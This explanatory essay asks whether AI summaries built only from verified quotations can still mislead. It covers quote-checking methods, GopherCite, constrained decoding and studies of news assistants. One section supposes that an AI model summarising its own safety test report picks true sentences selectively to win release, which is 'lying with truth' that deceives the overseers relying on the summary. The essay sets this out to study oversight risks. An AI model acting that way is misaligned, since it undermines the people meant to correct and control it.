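# Does restricting AI summaries to verified quotations stop them from misleading?

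## What is a summary built from verified quotations, and what would it mean for one to mislead?

A summary built from verified quotations consists of passages that an AI system has copied from a source and a separate program has checked against the source's text. A passage counts as a *verified quotation* if the program finds an exact or nearly exact match, character for character. "Verified" refers only to that match, so a reader who sees only the quotations may still come away with a wrong idea of the document.

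Researchers sort summaries by where the wording comes from. An *extractive* summary contains only passages copied from the source, while a *freely written* one ("abstractive" in the research literature) is in the system's own words. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) describes a format between the two, in which word-for-word quotations supply the content and a few unquoted words join them. In the paper's version, built on OpenAI's GPT-4 language model, 82% of the words were inside quotation marks. The rest is *connecting text*, which a program that matches quotations against a source cannot check.

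### The case for quoting

AI systems that write text sometimes produce *hallucinations*, content that the source does not contain or that it contradicts. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word from machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence, to current usage, in which people often apply it to any fluent falsehood. In one of the paper's examples, a model is given a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. This answer is correct by the standards of general question answering, but in summarisation it counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage.

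A summary is *faithful* if it conveys what its source conveys, without adding to it or changing its meaning. In an example from *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), an article reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and an unfaithful summary states that the agency rejected it. A faithful summary can still be false. If the article had got the year wrong, a summary with the same wrong year would be faithful, and quoting the article would not correct the error.

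Restricting a summary to verified quotations can prevent it from inventing wording. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) built a search tool for computational linguistics papers that returns only passages copied from the papers, and they call it hallucination-free. That is fair as far as invented wording goes, because the tool adds no words of its own. The remaining difficulty is choosing the passages. On a test set of 100 pairs of query and text, their best model scored 53.6 out of 100 for overlap with the words that human annotators had highlighted. Some of the shortfall probably comes from using that highlighting as the standard, since the annotators found the choice hard and partly subjective. For a single query, they cut one relevant text from about 4,700 characters to 92 and kept three quarters of another.

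Quotation also saves the reader work. Readers of an exact quotation only need to check whether it means the same thing in its original context, while readers of a paraphrase must also check the rewording. When Worledge and colleagues timed people verifying cited answers, the freer formats took up to three times as long as the more extractive ones, but people rated the freer answers up to 200% more useful.

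In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), a libel case about quotations that a journalist had allegedly altered, the U.S. Supreme Court observed that quotation marks indicate to readers that they have the speaker's own words, which lets them judge for themselves instead of relying on the author's account. The Court also warned that an exact quotation can distort meaning when taken out of context, even though the speaker used every word of it. Misleading quotations are a problem because readers are less guarded when they see quotation marks.

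### Verbatim, in context, representative

To *mislead*, as used here, is to lead a reasonable reader to a conclusion that the whole source does not warrant, whether or not any statement is false. *RCMN* (Yi, 2026), a framework for analysing public messages, uses a similar idea, the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence supports. One of its cases is a social media post that gives figures for a US poverty measure under two presidents. Checking each figure would reveal no errors, but the post suggests that one president's policies cut poverty and the other's raised it, and it leaves out the pandemic and the temporary relief programmes that came with it.

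American securities law calls a statement that is true but omits a critical qualification a *half-truth*. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024; text on FindLaw), the Supreme Court distinguished half-truths from *pure omissions*, where a speaker says nothing. The rule at issue covers only half-truths. A summary is never a pure omission, because it gives readers some information about the document, and whatever it leaves out affects how they understand what it includes.

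Suppose a company tests an AI model before release, and the full test report reads: "The model passed 18 of 20 tests. Both failures involved deleting files without permission. We do not recommend release until this is fixed." A manager who has not read the report must use a summary of it to decide whether to release the model. The summary's quotations are *verbatim* if their words appear in the source. They are *in context* if they mean in the source what they seem to mean in the summary. They are *representative* if together they give the same picture as the whole source.

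| What the manager sees | Verbatim | In context | Representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full three sentences | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "18 of 20 tests passed. Both failures involved deleting files without authorisation. We advise against release until this is fixed." | No | Yes | Yes |
| The testers "recommend release". | Yes | No | No |
| "The model passed 18 of 20 tests." | Yes | Yes | No |

The misquotation in the second row is harmless, but a program that requires exact wording would reject it, just as it would reject the harmful invention "The model passed all 20 tests". The Supreme Court took the opposite approach in *Masson*, holding that when a public figure sues over a deliberately altered quotation, the alteration counts only if it materially changes the meaning. Because a matching program compares only characters, it is stricter than the law about harmless slips. It also misses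 the fault in the third row, where the two quoted words do appear side by side in the report, but right after "do not".

A summary can also lose context when it quotes only whole sentences. If it gives the first and last sentences of the report and skips the middle one, the manager reads that the model passed 18 of 20 tests and that the testers do not recommend release "until this is fixed". In the report, "this" refers to the deletion of files, but the manager can't tell that from the summary and might well suppose that the testers want a perfect score. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, call this incomplete coreference. It is one of five ways they found that copied text can convey something its source does not. Another is a residual category for summaries that mislead even though the source supports every sentence in them.

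The summary in the last row of the table quotes the sentence about 18 tests in full, and the sentence means the same thing in the summary as in the source. The summary misleads because it leaves out the other two sentences. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) lists what a summary can drop while every statement in it remains supported: a decision, a qualification, a quantity or a condition on which the source's meaning depends. The one-sentence summary drops a decision (no release), the condition attached to it (until the fault is fixed) and a qualification that changes how readers should interpret the score (the failures were destructive). The paper also explains that such gaps are hard to catch because a missing fact leaves no stretch of output for anyone to inspect.

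Some checks are not designed to catch omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) includes the full instructions for an AI checker that its developers used on machine-written clinical notes. The instructions say that information in the conversation but missing from the note is not an error, and that the checker must not flag it. This definition of faithfulness is defensible, since a summary has to leave most things out. But the one-sentence summary of the test report meets that definition and would still mislead the manager.

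Unlike whether a quotation is verbatim, whether it is representative also depends on what the reader wants to know. The first sentence of the report is enough for someone who only wants to know how many tests the company ran, but it is close to the worst sentence for the manager to read alone. Selective quotation can also make a model look worse than it is. Quoting only "Both failures involved deleting files without permission" leaves out the 18 passes and could make a mostly sound model look hopeless.

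The text connecting the quotations can also mislead. A system could write that the model is nearly ready for release and cite the verified quotation about 18 tests, even though the quotation doesn't support that claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well quotations support the claims next to them. The researchers asked fourteen language models to answer 222 clinical questions from medical guidelines and attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. Claude Opus 5, one of the best at quoting, supplied a verbatim quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. When a quotation fell short, it usually supported part of the claim but left out a detail. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%, so in most cases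 the evidence existed and the model had quoted too little of it.

### Accident and motive

A summary can mislead by accident or because the system that produced it gains from creating a particular impression. Whether restricting summaries to verified quotations stops them from misleading is therefore two questions, one for each cause.

Accidental distortion is common in freely written summaries. Using *OmitEHR* (2026), a tool that looks for facts missing from AI-written summaries of hospital stays, two clinicians reviewed 25 admissions and confirmed an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions per summary, counting any that at least one of them accepted. A rival method found 3.3, so the count depends on how thoroughly one looks, but nobody had asked for any of the omissions. Accidental distortion can also be slanted. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), a study of AI summaries of clinical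 trials, an annotator scored summaries from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The average for selective reporting was 2.71, which the study interprets as a tendency to present results favourably. The slant is mild, and only one person judged it, on 51 pairs of outputs. The average for unsupported claims, the fault that quotation most directly prevents, was far worse at 1.55. On these figures, switching to quotation would have dealt with the larger problem and left the smaller one in place.

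Motivated distortion doesn't require inventing anything. Suppose the model that deleted the files also writes the summary of its own test report, and its training has favoured whatever gets a model released. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, use the phrase "lying with truth" for selecting and arranging truthful statements so that the audience reaches a chosen conclusion. Psychologists call the human habit *paltering*. An AI system can do something similar without consciously scheming if its training rewarded summaries that left readers with a certain impression.

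The verbatim check passes any selection of whole sentences from a report. A report of three sentences allows seven selections, and a report of forty allows more than a trillion. A system whose goal is accuracy will sometimes choose badly among them, and a system with a stake in the outcome can search them for the one that best serves it.

The two problems also call for different evidence. If omissions are accidental, checking a few hundred summaries gives an error rate that should roughly hold for similar documents. That inference fails for a system with a motive to mislead, because it may summarize routine documents well and distort only the few where it has something to gain. A low average error rate is therefore much weaker evidence against motivated distortion than against accidental omissions.

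### Why supervisors of AI depend on selected evidence

The motivated case matters most when the document is about an AI system and the reader is supposed to keep that system in check. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods that let people, or weaker AI systems, supervise AI systems that know or can do more than they do. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes two definitions with different emphases. Amodei and colleagues (2016) focused on making good use of limited human attention, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) on systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. In both cases the supervisor lacks either the time to read everything or the expertise to tell what matters, and so ends up reading a selection. Often only another AI system, or the one being supervised, is available to make that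 selection.

This is already happening at the companies that build the models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues, who also quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying that researchers increasingly depend on the models "even to perceive the world". Safety testing has also come to rely on AI. When Anthropic released its testing tool Petri in October 2025, it said that models can behave in far more ways than researchers can test by hand. In Petri, one AI model simulates the scenarios and another scores the transcripts. Anthropic has used it to assess the safety of each of its Claude models since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

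Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading lab using formal scalable oversight protocols in production. Those protocols are still experimental, but people routinely rely, informally, on what an AI reads and reports. One experimental set-up, *consultancy*, closely resembles the manager's position. A single informed adviser, who may be arguing for a wrong answer, tries to convince a judge who has not read the source. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that, in consultancies with human participants, many of the judges' mistakes occurred because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

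## How does a system check a quotation, and what does the check prove?

A program checks a quotation by searching the source for it, so it has to know which words the model is offering as a quotation and which document they should come from. GopherCite, a question-answering system from the AI company DeepMind, provides both in a fixed answer format. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) describe training it to write a claim, then the title of a document, then a passage from that document, with special markers around each part. For a question about the cartoon Scooby-Doo, the claim was "A Great Dane dog", the title was "Scooby-Doo", and the passage was a sentence that introduces the characters and mentions "their talking Great Dane".

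With this format, a program can check that the quotation was copied exactly, and people can judge whether the passage supports the claim. Later systems kept this division of work but differ in how they get the copying right. Some let the model write freely and search for the quotation afterwards. Others restrict the model while it writes so that it can only copy, and others accept an inexact quotation and replace it with the passage it resembles.

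### Searching for the quotation afterwards

The simplest method is to tell the model to quote exactly and then check what it wrote. During GopherCite's training, a program deducted points if the cited title didn't belong to a document the model had received, or if the quoted passage differed from the source in anything but capitalization. It also deducted points for missing or very short passages. A minimum length matters because a one-character quotation would almost always match the source.

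How often a model passes such a test depends heavily on the model and the task. After brief training, GopherCite's largest version copied perfectly about 75% of the time. In *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models to put their quoted evidence in brackets. The share of bracketed passages that appeared word for word in the source ranged from 37%, for Mistral-Nemo on one set of medical questions, to 96%, for Qwen3 on another. Some of the failures read smoothly. For example, one source described a test for air traffic controllers as open to "anyone irrespective of experience", and a model quoted it as "anyone in the general public".

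Larger models can also fail when they have to reproduce a particular passage. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models to extract whole clauses from contracts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the three large commercial or frontier systems they tried, got 56% exactly right. This test is harder than the one in which Claude Opus 5 supplied verbatim quotations for 98% of its claims, because Claude could choose what to quote. The models in the contract test also had to start and stop in the right places and fit the clause into a structured format.

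A search of the source text catches only one of the two kinds of copying error in that study. One model, copying a random key, changed "IPv" to "Ipv", which any exact comparison would reject. Another model had to extract from a scientific article the full procedure for introducing genetic material into cells. It stopped after the first sentence, leaving out the sentence about the control cells. A search would accept the shortened passage because it still occurs in the article.

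An ordinary program should do the searching, because a language model may report a match that doesn't exist. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models detect when a legal citation points to the wrong page. Many of the passages quoted the cited authority, so a model could have found the error by looking for the quoted words. When OpenAI's GPT-5 wrongly accepted a citation in the hard cases that included a quotation, the quoted words were missing from the cited page 92% of the time. In roughly two-thirds of all wrongly accepted citations, the models' answers included a claim that the page "expressly states" or "directly supports" the point. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, but a text search would have caught the missing quotations with very little computation.

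Exact matching can reject a quotation over a harmless difference as small as a space. Signé and colleagues also tested DistilBERT, an older model that can only select a passage from the source. Even its output matched only 99.4% of the time, because converting it back into text sometimes changed the spacing or punctuation. Developers therefore often loosen the comparison, and a loose match may still be labeled "exact". The code in *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026), for example, computes a similarity score between 0 and 1 and labels a quotation "exact" at 0.8 or above.

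The score is twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the two texts. The last sentence of the test report from the previous section, "We do not recommend release until this is fixed.", has 48 characters. Deleting "not" and one space leaves 44, all of which match, so the score is 88 divided by 92, or about 0.96. By this measure, a quotation that reverses the testers' advice is exact. The measure can also reject accurate quotations, because the code compares the quotation with a whole passage. A perfect 100-character quotation from a 1,000-character passage scores only 0.18, and the code labels it "inaccurate". It helps to find out what rule produced a "verified" mark before relying on it.

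### Restricting the model to copying

*Constrained decoding* prevents the miscopying instead of catching it later. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and picks the next token. The software can block a token by setting its score to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero.

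Signé and colleagues use this in a system they call constrained hybrid decoding. The model writes freely until it produces an opening bracket, which switches on the restriction. The software then allows a token only if the quotation, with that token added, still appears unbroken in a supplied passage. The only other option is a closing bracket, which ends the quotation and lifts the restriction. To find the permitted tokens quickly, the software builds an index of every stretch of the supplied text that runs from some point to the end.

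The software controls each word within a quotation, but the model still decides where the quotation begins and ends. If the model opens a bracket and writes "We do" from the test report, the only permitted next word is "not", because that is the only way the report continues. The model therefore can't quote "We do recommend release". But it can open the bracket at "recommend" and copy only "recommend release". It can also copy "We do not recommend release" and stop before "until this is fixed".

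The method is very good at ensuring that quotations are exact. Between 98.1% and 100% of the bracketed passages were verbatim, across all three models and every set of questions. The remaining failures seem to come from how models split text into tokens. Sometimes a model writes the opening bracket and the next letter as a single token, so the software doesn't detect the bracket and the restriction stays off.

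On one medical dataset, answers took 6.0 to 6.6 seconds with the restriction, compared with 1.6 to 2.5 seconds for the same models without it. The restriction barely reduced answer quality. With Llama 3.1, a standard measure of word overlap with reference answers fell by 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one medical set, Mistral-Nemo extracted the correct answer more often with the restriction, 41.5% of the time instead of 30.9%.

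The slowdown doesn't seem inherent to exact copying. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang and colleagues built CopyGen, an add-on that estimates how long a copied passage should be, proposes the whole passage at once, and keeps as much as passes a token-by-token check. With three small models, it raised exact reproduction from 52% to 70% on average and made writing about fifteen times as fast. A simple mask that allowed only text consistent with the source did no better than ordinary writing, averaging 51.6%. The mask couldn't identify where the requested passage should start and stop. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples of the task brought the average to 91%.

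Choosing which text to extract remains harder than copying it, and Signé and colleagues acknowledge that the language model still makes that choice.

### Repairing a near miss

Models often write a quotation that is wrong by only a word or two, and a system can repair it instead of discarding it. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) compares repair with instructions alone and with constrained decoding in a framework called FullCite, which requires a model to follow every claim with a document's identifier and a verbatim passage from that document. In the repair version, a program compares the quotation the model wrote with the passages in the named document and substitutes the most similar one.

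The program measures similarity by dividing the number of distinct words the two passages share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. It accepts a match at 0.7 or above. In one case, the source described "culturally responsible learning environments" and the model wrote "culturally responsive". Repair restored the source's wording. The constrained version would have rejected the answer when it reached that word and started again from the beginning.

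Repairing a loose match is safer than labelling it "exact", because the reader ends up with the source's own words. If a model quotes the test report as "We do recommend release until this is fixed", the attempt shares eight of nine words with the real sentence and scores 0.89, so the program would put "not" back. But it would not correct the claim that introduces the quotation. A model that misquoted the advice has probably misreported it too, so the summary would claim that the testers recommend release and then quote them saying they don't, though the reader could at least see the contradiction.

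The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, one of the two models, on three sets of questions. "Overlap" is a score out of 100 for how closely the quoted passages match those marked as the right evidence. The refusal rates are for each method as a whole, since the paper does not split them by model.

| Question set | Measure | Instructions only | Constrained decoding | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
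| ASQA (ambiguous factual questions) | Overlap | 12.8 | 55.1 | 61.9 |
| | Refusals | 0.2% | 56.6% | 41.7% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | Overlap | 6.2 | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| | Refusals | 0% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| ExpertQA (questions from 32 fields) | Overlap | 5.6 | 27.2 | 28.4 |
| | Refusals | 0.1% | 17.6% | 17.9% |

Both stricter methods produce much better evidence with this model, though the biomedical scores stay low. The other model, Gemma-3-12B, improved on two of the sets but fell from 28.8 to about 21 on the biomedical one. The drawback is that when a model fails to produce a valid quotation after several attempts, the system replies that it can't answer from the documents provided. For a manager deciding on a release, a refusal is usually better than an invented quotation, but people will be tempted to switch off the check if the system refuses half the questions.

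FullCite also shows that a document's position affects whether a model quotes it. Each biomedical question came with five documents, and with instructions alone, about 82% of the citations pointed to the first two. Constrained decoding and repair, which change how well a model copies a passage, left that share almost unchanged.

### What a match proves

A successful strict check proves only that the quotation, apart from any differences the program is set to ignore, is an unbroken run of characters in the program's copy of the named source. Not every system checks the quotation against a named source. Signé and colleagues count a passage as verbatim if it occurs in any of the texts supplied to the model, so a system that used their rule and also named a source would need a separate check that the name is right.

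The guarantee doesn't extend to the connecting text. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang and colleagues assessed clinical claims whose quotations had passed the verbatim check. The quotations fully supported 36% of the claims by GPT-4.1 mini, 79% of those by GPT-5 mini and 62% of those by the newer GPT-5.4 mini. Long claims were fully supported less often for two of the three models. GPT-5.4 mini's quotations fully supported 77% of its claims under 25 words but only about half of those with 35 words or more, presumably because a longer claim has more details to support.

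Some systems check whether the sources support the connecting text, which string matching can't do. In *VeriCite*, Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025) use a second model to test whether the passages cited for each statement imply it, and discard the statements that fail. The second model can be wrong, so a pass is weaker evidence that the sources support a statement than a string match is that a quotation's wording is accurate.

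A match also doesn't show who is speaking. One of the wrong pages that GPT-5 accepted in the legal test came from a dissent, an opinion by a judge who disagreed with the court's decision. A sentence copied from a dissent does appear in the case, but a reader who sees it next to the case's name could easily take it for the ruling. A test report might also quote the developer's opinion that a model is "ready for release" in order to disagree with it, and the program would still match the phrase.

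Ellipses weaken the guarantee further. GopherCite's developers wrote example answers to guide the model, and one quotes an accounting article as "The balance sheet [...] best demonstrates the basic accounting equation". In the article, "The balance sheet" opens one sentence and "best demonstrates" comes two sentences later, after the words "This statement". The shortened quotation is accurate because the statement is the balance sheet. But if a program checks the pieces on either side of an ellipsis separately, it will also accept "We [...] recommend release". A program that requires one unbroken string would reject that quotation but still accept a sentence cut off before its final condition.

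Finally, a match does not show whether the source is reliable or serious, or what else it contains. GopherCite illustrates both problems best, because its developers trained it on human judgements of quoted evidence and then tested whether its answers were true.

### Training a model to quote relevant evidence

Menick and colleagues started with Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They showed it a few worked examples, had it generate tens of thousands of answers with quotations, and paid raters to pick out the good ones. They then used about 5,000 good answers to teach Gopher the format.

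Next, the raters compared pairs of answers to the same question and judged whether each answer was *plausible*, meaning a reasonable reply in a conversation, and *supported*, meaning the quotation was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. An answer could meet one standard without meeting the other. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, the system answered that they are the only fruit that does, and quoted a page with exactly that statement. The raters marked the answer as supported but not plausible, since it doesn't explain anything. When asked when the pubs ran dry in a poem about a rugby match, the system gave a plausible answer with a date, but the answer was not supported because the quoted lines contain no date.

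The researchers used about 33,000 rated pairs to train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer. They used it to train GopherCite further by reinforcement learning, which makes highly scored answers more likely. They also used it to pick the highest-scoring answer from up to 64 candidates for each question.

Raters judged 80% of the best system's answers both plausible and supported on 115 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. That was close to the 83.5% for human-selected answers and evidence. On 121 questions from ELI5, a set of requests for explanations from a Reddit forum, the system scored 67%. The samples are small, so the system's scores have margins of error of about six or seven percentage points. When the researchers let the system decline the 30% of questions on which the reward model scored its answers lowest,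 its scores on the remaining questions rose to above 90% on Natural Questions and above 80% on ELI5.

Verbatim evidence can be useless, and GopherCite's evidence was useful mostly because the system had learned which passages to choose. When the researchers paired correct answers to the Google questions with a random sentence from the right Wikipedia article, raters accepted 3.5% of them. With the article's first sentence, they accepted 19.1%. All of those sentences would pass a string match. On the ELI5 questions, a version of Gopher that could quote only verbatim text but had seen just a few examples scored 21%, against 67% for the fully trained system.

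The system learned from raters who saw only the passages it had chosen. The researchers told raters to use nothing outside the rating app, to assume that Wikipedia is always correct, and to treat shorter evidence as a reason to prefer an answer. Raters were supposed to reject answers they already knew were false, but not to look anything up. The reward model didn't receive the full document either, because the researchers wanted it to judge on the same basis as the raters. As a result, the training could hardly penalise a passage that the next paragraph of the source contradicted. A system trained this way learns to produce evidence that looks sufficient to someone who hasn't read the source.

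Menick and colleagues warn that their method doesn't rule out cherry-picked quotations. For example, it could cite a study to a reader who doesn't know that several others failed to replicate it. They add that on contested questions, a quotation can present one side's view as established fact. As a remedy, they suggest a second AI system that quotes evidence against the claim.

### Supported but untrue

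Raters twice judged GopherCite's answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. With the quotations in view, they found 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported. They then judged the answers without the quotations, using a list of trusted correct and incorrect answers, and only 22.2% counted as both truthful and informative.

Two of the failures explain most of the gap. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted an article about the drink, which gives the company's slogan as "it gives you wings". When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted an article about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*, whose main character is a fireman who burns outlawed books and the houses they are hidden in. Raters marked both answers as supported, although their comments suggest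 they knew the answers weren't literally true. Both quotations were verbatim, but the answers left out what the rest of each sentence or the page's title made clear, that the source was describing a slogan or a story.

Raters did not accept every answer based on a joke. The system used a humour page about palm reading to answer that the lines on your hand mean "you are a heartless pig", and raters judged that answer neither plausible nor supported.

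Quoting barely changed the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both truthful and informative. The original Gopher, which did not quote, scored 21.2% on this measure, and GopherCite scored 22.2%. Gopher scored higher on truthfulness alone, at 31.0% against 22.4%, because TruthfulQA counts "no comment" as truthful and Gopher avoided answering more often. With quoting, wrong answers came with evidence that raters often accepted.

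Part of the problem is that some true answers are rarely written down. Hardly anyone has published a statement that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a system that must quote something can easily find a passage supporting the false answer but none supporting the true one. GopherCite correctly answered a question about how much of the brain people use because there are pages debunking the ten per cent myth.

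A better source may help. In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) trained models to reproduce memorised Wikipedia text without being given any documents. Their method, Quote-Tuning, generates several answers to a question and measures the share of each answer's 25-character stretches that also occur in Wikipedia. It then trains the model to prefer answers with a higher share, using pairs of similar length so that the model doesn't simply learn to write shorter or longer answers. For Llama 2, the share rose from 35% to 55% on Google questions and from 26% to 59% on continuations of Wikipedia articles.

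On TruthfulQA, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose modestly, from 46.6% to 51.5%, even though nobody had trained the model for truthfulness. Some of the gain may come from caution, since the model also gave slightly fewer informative answers. The results aren't directly comparable with GopherCite's because the models and judges were different. Still, it seems plausible that drawing on a carefully edited encyclopedia works better than quoting whatever a web search returns.

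Quote-Tuning's check is weaker than GopherCite's, though. A match shows that a stretch of text occurs somewhere in Wikipedia but doesn't identify the article. The score also doesn't distinguish one long quotation from many short ones, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. Halves of two unrelated sentences, joined together, would score well because only the few stretches that cross the join would fail to match.

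### Claims with no sentence to quote

Some true claims follow from a text without being stated in it. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher". Quotations about presidents' careers would support it only if they covered every president. They also mention statistical claims, such as "fewer than 30% of Wikipedia articles about plants contain the word 'foam'", which someone has to establish by counting.

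FullCite gives a rough idea of how common the problem is. When preparing their data, Yeginbergen and colleagues discarded about 850 questions because their documents didn't state the evidence directly. For a question about who won the Battle of Philippi in the American Civil War, for instance, the document was a short biography of one of the generals, which doesn't mention the battle. Even after this filtering, the strict versions refused to answer around half of the ASQA questions, and the researchers suspect that many of the remaining documents still lacked a sentence the model could quote. Some of the refusals may just be failures to follow the format.

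Summaries often need claims of this kind. If the test report listed twenty results without a total, it would not contain the sentence "The model passed 18 of 20 tests." A system restricted to quotations would have to reproduce all twenty results or leave the total out. If the testers never checked whether the deleted files could be recovered, that might be the most important thing for the manager to know, but the report probably wouldn't mention it. The system could mention the gap only in its connecting text, and the manager would have to read the whole report to confirm it, because no quotation would prove it.

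## How do quotation-only summaries compare with freely written ones?

A freely written summary can make a point that no sentence in the source states, but it is more likely to contain invented content. How much more likely depends on the models, the documents and what researchers count as an error.

Many early measurements used CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles with short human-written summaries. Zhang and colleagues cite two of them in *Extractive is not Faithful*. In 2018, Cao and colleagues found that about 30% of machine-written summaries contained something the source didn't support. In the 2021 FRANK benchmark, about 42% of summaries were unfaithful under a broader definition that also covered confusing references and bad grammar. Both figures are outdated because they describe systems far weaker than today's language models.

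Since 2023, the AI company Vectara has published a leaderboard of how often models hallucinate when they summarise articles. It later introduced a harder, private set of articles. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* gives May 2026 rates of 10.4% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10.6% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. Some smaller models did better. The claim-checking site Lenz lists three at 5.5%, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini.

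These rates come from a detection program, which also makes mistakes. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), Vectara's researchers write that specialised detectors and language models acting as judges both still struggle to identify hallucinations accurately. A detector may also flag an addition that most readers would welcome, such as the name of the country a city is in. This might partly explain why the larger models score worse, since they have more background knowledge to add, but the rates alone can't confirm this.

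Answering questions about a whole set of documents may be harder than summarizing one article. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested three tools on such questions and found hallucinations in 12 of 40 answers. They appeared in 6 of 15 answers from ChatGPT, 4 of 10 from Gemini, and 2 of 15 from NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites passages from the user's documents. The researchers credit the explicit citations for NotebookLM's lower rate, which is plausible, but with so few answers per tool the difference could easily be luck.

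Freely written summaries can also become less faithful towards the end. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025), this happened in short summaries by three of four small open models, even when the source was short. Longer summaries were worse. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote 45 sentences about a text of 8,000 tokens, its faithfulness score had fallen below 0.6 by the end. In a quotation-only summary, the copying stays exact to the end if a program checks every quotation against the source.

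### Invented quotations in answers about the news

Quotation marks alone do not protect readers from being misled, as public broadcasters found when they tested AI assistants that were not restricted to verified quotations. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged 2,709 answers to questions about the news from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, collected in May and June 2025. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) defines a significant issue as something that could materially mislead the user.

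Direct quotations appeared in 1,053 of the answers, and 12% of those answers had significant problems with the accuracy of the quoted words. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which quoted least. Some quotations seem to have been made up. Gemini, for instance, wrote that the Hungarian leader Viktor Orbán "is described as" Putin's "bridgehead in the EU" and cited a source that doesn't contain the phrase.

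Other quotations were altered versions of real statements. When the BBC asked why refuse workers in Birmingham were on strike, Perplexity quoted a union leader as saying that members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions". The wording in the BBC article was "can't afford to have savage pay cuts". That change mostly affects the tone, but another changed the content. The European Parliament had said that the criteria for joining the EU "are not up for negotiation", but in Perplexity's version of the sentence they "remain unmet".

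A matching program would have rejected all of these. The EBU's toolkit lists four ways in which assistants get quotations wrong: inventing them, altering them, naming the wrong speaker and not clearly marking what is a quotation. Checking quotations against the source catches the invented and altered ones. It wouldn't have helped when ChatGPT took a Ukrainian minister's description of a minerals deal as "balanced and fair" and attributed it to President Zelensky, because the words were in the source. So verification would probably have removed most, but not all, of the 12%.

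Restricting summaries to verified quotations would have done much less about missing context than about altered quotations. The journalists rated missing context a significant issue in 14% of all answers. The worst example in the study has both faults. Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and Gemini replied with lines from a satirical radio segment, including a lewd joke, as if they were news. It had also altered one of the lines. The study says the answer was one-sided and read like a selection of quotations. Correcting the altered line would still have left the answer using a comedian's joke as evidence on a serious question.

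The EBU study followed a smaller one that the BBC published in February 2025. In 62 answers containing quotations from BBC articles, the BBC found eight quotations that were altered or missing from the article cited. The BBC's summary, which Nieman Lab repeated, presented this as 13% of the quotations. That figure, the study's best known, needs correcting because 62 is the number of answers, and the share of faulty quotations was lower if some answers contained several. In one of the eight, Perplexity changed "kind, funny and brave soul" to "kind, loving, and brave soul" in a family's statement about the singer Liam Payne.

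The BBC also warned that an answer can mislead even when every sentence in it is accurate. ChatGPT and Copilot described the proposed limits on assisted dying in the UK as "strict" and cited the BBC. The word came from the MP who introduced the bill, and the assistants left out the opponents the BBC had also quoted. An exact, attributed quotation from the MP would have corrected the attribution but still given only one side.

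Assistants improved between the two studies. On BBC questions alone, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% in about six months, and the share with significant context problems fell from 22% to 13%. The models have changed several times since. Many of the errors came from searching the web, such as relying on an article that was years out of date, so the 45% is weak evidence of how often a model will misrepresent a document it is given.

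### Summaries made only of copied sentences

Zhang and colleagues tested how much can go wrong without any invented wording by running 16 extractive systems on 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. The resulting 1,600 summaries contained only sentences, or parts of sentences, from the articles in their original order. Four annotators, including two of the study's authors, spent about three months comparing the summaries with the articles. They found at least one of five types of problem in 484 summaries (30.3%).

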